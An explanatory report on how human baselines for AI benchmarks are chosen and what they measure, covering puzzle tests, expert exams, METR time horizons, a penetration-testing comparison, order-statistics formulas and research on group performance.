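# Individual experts, teams and competition fields as the human reference for AI

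## Which humans can an AI be measured against?

Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) usually report its score alongside a human score on the same tasks, called the human reference or baseline. The baseline may come from one hired expert, a panel of volunteers, the winners of a contest with thousands of entrants, or the record of a whole organisation. Reports often call all of these "humans", which leaves out important information because the same AI result can look ordinary compared with one group and superhuman compared with another.

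ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of visual puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The test-taker has to work out the unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won that year's contest with a program that scored 91.25% on a hidden set of these puzzles. This is far above the average person's score, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 60%. It is below the 100% that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives for human success on its *ARC-AGI-2* page, where it reports that at least two people have solved each task.

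Both human numbers come from the same round of testing. In early 2025 ARC Prize brought more than 400 members of the public to a test site in San Diego. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle, and a puzzle passed if two of them solved it within two attempts. The evaluation sets contain only puzzles that passed, so the selection rule fixed the 100% in advance. A puzzle counts as solved by "humans" even though seven or eight of the people who tried it may have failed, and no participant had to solve them all. The 60% is the better figure for judging whether software now outdoes a passer-by at abstract puzzles. The 100% is useful for checking whether any puzzles remain that some people can solve and the software can't, which is true of roughly one in eleven.

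### From one adult to an institution

Evaluators have at least seven human references to choose from, listed here from the least organised to the most.

1. A typical adult. Researchers recruit members of the public, give them the tasks, and take the average or the median.
2. A typical expert. Researchers hire people with the right qualifications, and each attempts the task alone. Their average result is a single-expert baseline.
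3. The best of several experts. The testing is the same, but researchers keep only the top result among k separate attempts, a best-of-k. A close relative is the pooled score, which credits the group with every item that at least one member solved. The people never cooperate; someone combines their results afterwards in a spreadsheet.
4. A composite expert. Researchers take the scores of strong specialists subject by subject and average them, as if one person had earned them all.
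5. A cooperating team. Several people share out a task, talk to each other and hand in one result. Researchers can assemble such a team themselves or borrow the results of teams that entered a contest.
6. The top of a competition field. An outside contest supplies the human results, and researchers look up where the AI's score would rank among all the entrants, or how its performance compares with the fastest of them.
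7. An institution, meaning a lasting organisation with divided labour, accumulated knowledge, assets and authority, such as a company, laboratory or agency. Nobody can sit one down for an afternoon's test. Evaluators have to work from its record: what it produced, in what time and at what cost.

This order reflects degree of organisation, not strength. The references differ in how they get their strength. A contest selects the best of many entrants, and involves no cooperation if they all work alone. A team combines what its members can do. An institution also divides labour among people who may never meet, and it keeps its knowledge and equipment when they leave. Which reference is stronger depends on the task. A hospital's staff, voting on each move, would probably lose at chess to a good club player, but they can run the wards for a week, which no chess champion could do.

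The choice of statistic can change what a score means even when the people stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, gives the test-taker small interactive games without instructions and compares the number of actions used with a human baseline. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played, about ten per game. ARC Prize first took the baseline for each level from the second-best player. It later switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that careful play could not match. The switch, together with a looser cap on the score for a single level, raised human and AI scores by only half a percentage point, but 100% now means matching the median player's efficiency rather than the second-best player's. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a special test setup. The claim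 that people can solve every game still depends on pooling results across players, since only 2 of 14 players finished one of the published games.

### Contests, and the software that enters them

Two kinds of contest provide ready-made fields of human competitors. Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A sponsor posts a problem and data, entrants submit predictions or programs, and the site automatically scores these against hidden answers and ranks the entrants on a leaderboard. ARC Prize runs its contest there, with one hidden set of 120 puzzles for the live ranking and another for the final result. A "team" on Kaggle may be a single person. High finishers in many of the site's contests earn bronze, silver or gold medals, and MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, uses those medal thresholds as its human reference.

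A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition. Each task hides a secret string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or system, and competitors score by finding the weakness and submitting the string. The organisers log the time of every solve. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, measures a task's difficulty by the time until a team first solved it.

The AI competitor in such comparisons is usually an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal and acts without step-by-step human direction. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry of this kind that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents tackle a puzzle independently, each writing and testing small programs in its own workspace, and another component, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the answers.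 So the AI side can have some organisation too, and "one AI against one human" may not describe either side very well.

Whether a leaderboard can serve as a human reference also depends on what its entrants did. The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard ranks people by the software they have built to solve grid puzzles, often with a good deal of AI inside it; none of them solve the puzzles by hand. Such a field becomes a human reference for AI only when an AI agent writes the software itself, as in MLE-bench.

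### An expert who does not exist

Some of the most quoted human reference scores are estimates rather than results from people who took the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the multiple-choice test MMLU, estimated "expert-level" accuracy at 89.8% across the test's many academic and professional subjects. Many of the questions come from real exams, and for these the estimate uses the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, who scores higher than 95% of candidates. On the US medical licensing exams, that accuracy is around 87%. Where no such data were available, the estimate relies on what the paper calls "an educated guess". The people who did take the test, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site, scored 34.5%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

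The 89.8% expert estimate for MMLU describes an imaginary person who is a strong candidate in medicine, law, physics and every other subject tested. No human has that breadth, but the depth is less exceptional. A 95th-percentile candidate in a medical licensing exam is very good but still some way below the best doctor in the country. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, surpassing this composite expert. A model could do this without being better than the top physicians at medicine or the top lawyers at law, and exam questions are a poor way to test whether it is.

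*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extends the composite to over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according to recent research on medieval Hebrew pronunciation. The exam also includes translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions (Texas A&M University, 2026). No single human could pass the whole exam, as Neuroscience News acknowledges in its article on it, though specialists may well find the questions in their own field easy.

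The way the organisers collected the questions also tilts the comparison. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed, though one model could get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. At that point, each question had a contributor who was supposed to know the answer and a set of models that had just got it wrong. Part of the early gap between "experts" and AI on this exam therefore came from the entry requirements, much like the 100% from San Diego.

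People still quote a human score. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, puts human experts' average accuracy on the exam above 90%. This figure can only make sense for specialists who each answer within their own field, and even then it looks too high. Phan and colleagues had expert reviewers check samples of 200 questions, with a right of reply for the authors, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health the rate was about 18%. An expert who judged as those reviewers did would match the official answers on roughly 85% of the questions, and on fewer if there were some the expert could not answer. An AI system that scored 88% might then fall below the quoted human figure but above what a panel of experts would actually score.

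### Sampling people who do exist

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from Google DeepMind, propose nearly the opposite in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. To assess how near AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, they ask whether a system can match people's cognitive abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). The AI's result would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. They want a broad sample to capture the range of human ability, but they set a minimum level of education because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people acquire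 at school.

The advantage of this reference is that it consists of living people who have taken the test. Readers can interpret a percentile in a described population, but not a bare score such as 89.8%. The weakness is that a sample of 1,000 adults has only ten people above the 99th percentile, and there may be no research mathematician or professional hacker among them. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample will capture the full scope of human capabilities. They mention a stronger test, in which the AI would have to match the highest scorer in the sample on every faculty, but note that it is hard to put error bars on a maximum.

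The proposal's human reference is also a composite. A system just above the median on all ten faculties would be roughly average in each but unusual as a whole, because few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were independent of each other, only one person in 1,024 would be (one half multiplied by itself ten times). The faculties are surely correlated, so the true share is larger, though still well under half.

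Everyone in the DeepMind sample works alone, as is usual in AI benchmarks. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once an AI working alone surpasses a human baseline, and that the usual benchmark compares solo AIs with solo humans. They would like more tests of people and AI working together, with solo benchmarks kept as an inexpensive first screen. Their main concern is how benchmarks steer the technology, but one finding they cite also bears on the choice of human reference. Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make a human–AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict what a more complex model will do. The AI that performs best alone is therefore not necessarily the most useful to a team, and the same is probably true of people.

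Some results against one human reference logically imply results against another. An AI that beats the best of ten experts at a task has also beaten their average, and one that solves everything in their pooled score has at least equalled each of them. But beating ten experts who work separately does not imply beating the same ten working together, or an agency with a budget, legal powers and forty years of files. Those inferences need evidence about how groups and organisations perform compared with separate experts.

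## What does a single-expert baseline measure?

A single-expert baseline measures how well someone who knows the field can solve a problem they have never seen, in limited time and for a fee. Evaluators decide whom to recruit, how to screen them, what to pay, how long to allow, which tools to permit, how to score the work and how to treat failed attempts. Each decision can change the baseline, sometimes by more than the difference between one AI model and its successor.

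### Recruiting, screening and pay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Calculating a time horizon therefore requires timing people as they do tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR's staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds, and outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity did the rest. The professionals had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

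Those are good credentials, but they don't include knowing the code. Kwa and colleagues measured how much that knowledge matters, using a small set of real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the software. A problem that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore be recorded as taking anywhere from two and a half to nine hours. The AI agents' success rate on these problems was consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer with little or no prior context.

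Evaluators can set a stronger baseline by screening more narrowly and letting people prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did both in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight AI research problems that tests whether a researcher can choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the problem each would face. Recent employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each person spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review, knowing the problem only in outline.

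Pay affects how hard people try. METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals a flat $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's network, so they earned nothing extra for finding more. The number of valid findings per person ranged from 3 to 13. Some of that spread may reflect effort, although the time people spent typing did not correlate with success. METR's speed bonus also encourages people to hurry, which shortens the recorded human times and therefore the AI's measured time horizon.

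### Hours and tools

The time allowed can decide whether experts or AI agents score higher. RE-Bench, published by METR in 2024, is a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. Wijk and colleagues had dozens of experts make eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time outscored the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they were well ahead. Those agents are long obsolete, but the reversal is a reason to ask how many hours the experts had, and whether they were still improving when they stopped, in any later claim that AI has beaten experts.

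Kwa and colleagues reused these attempts by counting every RE-Bench problem as eight hours long and setting the pass mark at the average score of the experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. They did this because the RE-Bench experts were told to get the best score they could in the session, whereas most of METR's longer tasks have a fixed target score and the human time varies. An AI has to match the average result to pass, and half of the experts would have failed if their scores were spread evenly around the mean.

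TasteVal gives people much longer. Each attempt can take up to 120 working hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. The median person worked for 67 hours, and nobody reached the 120-hour limit. Lin and colleagues asked their security professionals for at least ten hours, though most commercial tests of this kind run for one to two weeks.

Rules about tools have become harder to set. METR has people work in the same computing environment as the agents, records their screens, and discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Jaffe and Sherburn barred people from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but both human and AI researchers had to give their instructions to the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran all the code. This is a sensible way to compare judgment separately from coding, but it makes the human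 reference a researcher who thinks without AI, and few people in the field now work like that.

The arrangement was also new to the participants. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per human attempt and 0.5 per attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model. The human rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, so the effect on scores may have been small, but people were still learning the system during the test.

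### From attempts to a time horizon

To get a single human time for a task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. It multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average.

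Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each AI model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the model succeeds at a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was close to this ratio, with measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

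METR counts an AI's failures against its success rate but leaves human failures out of the calculation. For HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks, it kept 286 successful human attempts out of about 460 and dropped the rest, mainly because people had failed and sometimes because they had broken the rules. The people who fail are probably those who would have needed longest, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter and AI horizons smaller than they would otherwise be. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

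The growth rate is much less affected. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A bias that inflates every human time equally cancels out when models are compared with each other. It would not cancel out if METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler would need more data to test for that.

Human times for long tasks are often estimated rather than measured. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, partly because many of the human times were estimates and partly because the model had solved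 nearly all the tasks in the suite. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a time horizon of about one human working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The "week" is therefore a week of work with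 a checkable result, for a capable person who is new to the project.

Human completion time is also an inconsistent measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some evaluators instead compute horizons from first-solve times in hacking contests, which come from a very different group of people.

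### The best of two

At least two experts attempted each TasteVal problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt, which makes the reference stronger than a typical expert. The better of two people picked at random from a profession has a three in four chance of being above the median and, on average, stands at about the 67th percentile. Even if both were equally skilled, keeping the better result would mean keeping the luckier one. TasteVal averaged three attempts per problem (24 attempts on eight problems), which raises the expected rank to the 75th percentile of the experts who might have been hired.

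TasteVal averages each model's score over six attempts at a problem, so it compares a typical AI attempt with the best human one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, addresses this kind of mismatch by asking evaluators to justify any human summary statistic that is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, the experts' computing time divided by the model's at the same score. If the fastest expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The human reference here is a little stronger still, because at each score it uses whichever expert got there with the least computing. This makes it partly a composite of different experts' work.

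Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure is somewhat indirect because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units. The model's lead was smaller in its final scores, where it improved on a weak starting solution by 1.14 times as much as the experts did. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person, including salary at $119 an hour.

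These figures compare models with the best human attempt, so Opus 5.5's lead over an average expert must be larger than they show. The choice between the best and the average attempt as the baseline matters more for the models just behind it. GPT-6 Astra had a multiplier of 1.6, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it is unclear whether it was ahead of the best human attempts. It could well have been clearly ahead of the average attempt.

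Scoring may overstate the models' ability in another way. During the test, everyone could see how well a solution did on a set of practice data. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this information on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and no human attempted the harder versions, so the experts' results might have fallen as much. However, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, which models often failed to do.

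### Ten professionals on a live network

The security study is closer to a real job. Lin and colleagues had the ten professionals and several AI agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines while its staff and students were using it. The stronger version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of the ten people, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best person and 90.0 for the second best.

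Points depended on how severe each weakness was and how much technical skill it took to find and exploit. Lin and colleagues departed from standard practice by rewarding difficulty, since penetration testers are normally content with easy finds. If only severity had counted, ARTEMIS would still have come second, but the overall winner would have dropped to fourth and the person in fourth would have won. If only the number of valid findings had counted, ARTEMIS would have come third with nine, behind two people with 13 each. ARTEMIS ranks high under all three rules, but which person ranks best depends on the rule.

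About one in five of ARTEMIS's reports was a false alarm, whereas eight of the ten people submitted none. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues quote is for a weaker version, which beat only five of the ten. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 they give for a professional. These agents ran on models from 2025, so current ones would probably do better and cost less. Ten people were too few for meaningful significance tests, but it is fair to conclude that an agent could already compete with good professionals working alone for ten hours.

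### What the lone expert is denied

One of the ten participants noted a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it, though others reported it. On a normal job, a colleague reading the notes might have followed it up. Together the ten found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two people had spotted. That total gives an idea of how much a single expert misses on a large network, but it took ten people's hours, so it is not a fair target for one agent with one person's hours. Unlike the participants, who each worked alone, ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, each following up a different lead, while a separate component checked their reports before submission.

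Most single-expert baselines also leave out reviewers. An engineer's code usually goes to someone else before anyone relies on it, and a scientist's draft goes to co-authors, but these baselines score what the person hands in, including any mistakes a second reader would have caught. Familiarity with the work may matter even more, judging by the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers, which arose between individuals working alone.

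The argument for testing people alone is that it keeps the comparison controlled and repeatable. METR's tasks are self-contained so that neither the person nor the AI needs background knowledge that the other lacks. Both get the same instructions and tools, and the same program scores both. A team would add variables, such as who is on it, how long they have worked together and who is in charge, and another laboratory could hardly reproduce it. Testing a team would also be expensive. Kulveit and colleagues, who want more tests of people working with AI, accept that recruiting and coordinating human participants takes far more time and money than running a fixed benchmark.

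This is a good argument for using lone experts to track AI progress from one model to the next. It is a weaker argument for claims about how AI compares with a department, because the conditions that make the test repeatable also remove the department's advantages. Even for tracking progress, researchers can repeat a baseline only if they know how it was made. In *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025), Wei and colleagues criticised common faults in human baselines, including small samples and weak incentives. Readers often cannot check for these faults. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated how much time the people had.

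## How far above one expert do teams and fields stand?

Ten experts can outdo one by cooperating, or by working separately and having someone select the best result. A contest between teams gains from both cooperation and selection. Simple formulas give the size of each gain under ideal conditions, and experiments show how far real groups fall short of it.

### The best of many

Suppose that experts' scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of ten scores will then be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of a hundred 2.51, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. There is no exact general formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a close approximation for N people:

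expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4

If experts' test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the best of ten experts would score about 654 on average, the best of a hundred 751, and the best of a thousand 824, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. An AI that scored 700 would beat 98% of experts and the typical winner among ten, but not the typical winner among a hundred.

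A winning score also reflects luck, so it usually overstates the winner's lasting ability. If half the variance in scores comes from lasting ability and half from chance on the day, the winner among 100 people will average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in this contest but only about 1.25 in the next.

The winner also changes from task to task. In a group of 100, scores on two tests must correlate at about 0.91 before the same person has an even chance of coming top in both, according to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. An evaluator who takes the best human result on each of forty tasks is therefore likely to set a combined standard that no single entrant could match.

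### The fastest of many

Speed works the same way, except that people usually differ by multiples. Suppose the times people need for a hacking task have a median of four hours and follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With a log standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of people would take between 1.5 and 11 hours.

Let F(t) be the share of people who would finish within time t. The chance that none of N independent entrants has finished by then is (1 − F(t))^N. The typical (median) fastest time is the point where this chance is one half, which gives:

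F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N)

The CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* uses the same expression. With eight entrants, F(t) is 8.3%, so the typical winning time is 60 minutes, which only one person in twelve would beat. With 100 entrants the typical winning time is 20 minutes, and with 1,000 it is 10 minutes.

The task and the ability of the people attempting it are the same throughout. An AI that solved the task in 15 minutes would be 16 times as fast as the median person. It would beat the usual winner among 100 entrants but lose to the usual winner among 1,000. First-solve times, such as those Cybench uses, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many teams attempted the task.

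The result also depends heavily on how much people differ in speed. If the log standard deviation were 0.5, the typical fastest time would be two hours among eight entrants, 70 minutes among 100 and just under 50 minutes among 1,000.

These calculations assume that every entrant is an independent draw from one population, which is not true of real fields. Many entrants may have no realistic chance of winning. If 900 out of 1,000 have none, the contest behaves like one with 100 entrants, and the typical fastest time is 20 minutes instead of 10. A few strong entrants have the opposite effect. If ten of 100 entrants are professionals with a median time of one hour, and the other 90 still have a median of four, the typical fastest time falls from 20 minutes to about 12. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to a field's strength unless we know something about who they are.

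Entrants may also share methods, as on Kaggle, where many post working code during a contest, and this makes their results more alike. If the scores of any two entrants have a correlation of ρ, the expected lead of the best over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 entrants, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.51 to 1.77 standard deviations, about what 16 independent entrants would produce. Sharing probably also raises the average, so the winner may do better even with a smaller lead.

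### One member with the answer

For some problems, a group needs only one member who can find the answer, because the others will recognise it when they see it. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how well groups would do at these if talking to each other added nothing. If one person has a probability p of solving the problem, a group of N people has the probability:

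P(group) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A group of five people who each have a 20% chance of finding the right answer would succeed 67% of the time, and a group of ten would succeed 89% of the time. This is again an effect of selection, and here the group itself picks out the right answer.

Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that discussion helps. About twenty years earlier, Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. On the first puzzle, which involves ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts that 46% of groups would succeed, and three of the five did. On the third puzzle it predicts 33%, and two of the five succeeded. With so few groups, chance could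 easily explain both differences.

The second puzzle did not fit, because none of the 21 individuals solved it but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon proposed that a problem may have stages, and that different members may solve different ones. Suppose that one person in ten can solve a two-stage problem alone, and that the stages are equally hard and independent. Each person then has a 32% chance of solving each stage. Four people working separately would produce a solution 34% of the time, and cooperating by passing on what they have solved would raise that to 61%.

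Both versions overstate the benefit when people get stuck on the same problems. If ten experts each have a 40% chance of solving half the problems in a set and no chance of solving the rest, each will solve 20% of the set on average, and the ten together will solve about 50%, not 89%. Adding more experts like them could not raise the total above 50%.

### Averaged judgements

Many questions, such as what a bridge will cost, have no answer that people recognise on sight. A group can average its members' estimates instead. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is:

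σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

When errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/N, so ten people cut it to a tenth. When errors are correlated, the variance still falls as the group grows, but never below ρσ², which is what 1/ρ independent judges would achieve. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent judges, 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and no group is equivalent to more than five. At 0.5 the limit is two. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares in full, such as forgetting inflation. The same limit applies to teams of AI agents, which may share many errors if they run on the same model.

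Very large groups can lose some of the benefit. Couzin, who studied the question with Kao, told PsyPost that a group can grow so large that it relies too much on highly correlated information.

Discussion can improve on a simple average if people use it to work out the answer. In experiments led by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, some groups watched a video telling them to break an estimate into smaller parts and calculate the answer, while others were told to share their first guesses. The groups that broke the problem up had errors 0.26 standard deviations smaller, according to Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Averaging the answers of individuals who used the method on their own did not bring the same benefit.

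### What groups lose

The psychologist Ivan Steiner explained in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) that a group's potential depends on how a task combines its members' contributions. Lorge and Solomon's puzzles are disjunctive tasks, in which one member's success is enough. Averaging estimates is a compensatory task, because one person's error can offset another's. In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the group's output is the sum of its members' contributions. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member matters most. If ten people each independently do their part correctly 90% of the time, all ten will succeed only 35% of the time.

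Steiner used the term "process loss" for the amount by which a group falls short of its potential. Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of solving a problem. If they solve it only half the time as a group, instead of the predicted 67%, the process loss is 17 percentage points. They may have talked over the person with the right answer, or each relied on the others to do the thinking.

Researchers measure the gains and losses from working together by comparing real groups with nominal groups, meaning the same number of people working separately. They can test whether the real group beats a random member of the nominal group or its best member.

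In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared groups with individuals on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six. The groups beat a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best individual on only five. They beat the best individual in 26% of the combinations of task, complexity and group size. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

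Groups did best when people could check whether an answer was right. They had a clear advantage at making words from letters and none at writing advertisements, though both call for creativity. Tasks that divide into separate parts also favoured groups. When asked for ways to categorise food, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but three people working separately might well have produced more in total than a group.

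An earlier experiment, reported in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021), shows where the losses come from. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. The easiest version had six students and two rules, and harder ones had up to 18 of each. The experiment compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals, and used an earlier round to identify the best individuals. This removes much of the luck from the comparison and resembles how an employer can hire the person with the best record.

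The groups' solutions were better than a random individual's by about 0.13 standard deviations and worse than the highest scorer's by about 0.08. Both differences are small, and the second was barely statistically significant. On the most complex version, however, the groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and achieved more per minute than the most efficient ones. These comparisons use elapsed time, and each minute of a group's work took three people's time.

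Almaatouq and colleagues logged every move, so they could see how groups and individuals spent their time. Groups reached a first solution sooner than individuals, and on complex tasks they also reached their best solution sooner. But they kept searching after they had found it, and they took longer to agree to submit. These delays were about the same at every level of complexity, while the time saved grew as tasks became more complex. In 14% of cases, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. A leader with the power to stop the discussion, or a button for saving the best solution so far, might prevent some of these delays and errors.

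Groups sometimes beat their best member. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people to work out which digits the letters in a code stood for by proposing equations and seeing the answers. Scientific American reports that groups of three, four and five did better than the best individuals, while pairs only equalled the better of two people working separately. Groups of four and five were no better than groups of three, according to the British Psychological Society. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found that groups of three also beat the best individuals on similar arithmetic puzzles. Anyone can check a proposed answer to such puzzles, the condition that also favoured groups in the 20-task experiment.

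The experiments suggest that a small group will usually beat its typical member but often fall short of its best one. They mostly involved strangers doing short tasks that required no special training. They are weak evidence about a surgical team or a security firm, because professionals who have worked together for years may lose less to the difficulties of working together, and their skills may complement each other better.

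### Are some teams good at everything?

If some teams were good at every kind of task, evaluators could use a strong one as a general human reference. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) reported in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. They tested 699 people, in groups of two to five, on varied tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single statistical factor, which they called c, explained about 43% of the variation in scores.

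The c factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports a correlation of 0.52 for a game of computer checkers in the first study and 0.28 for an architectural design task in the second, so c accounted for about 27% and 8% of the variation. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated only 0.15 with c. Groups did better when members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

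Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six samples and found no support for a general factor that explains much of how groups perform. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply. Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group scores, which would mean that c largely reflects how intelligent the members are.

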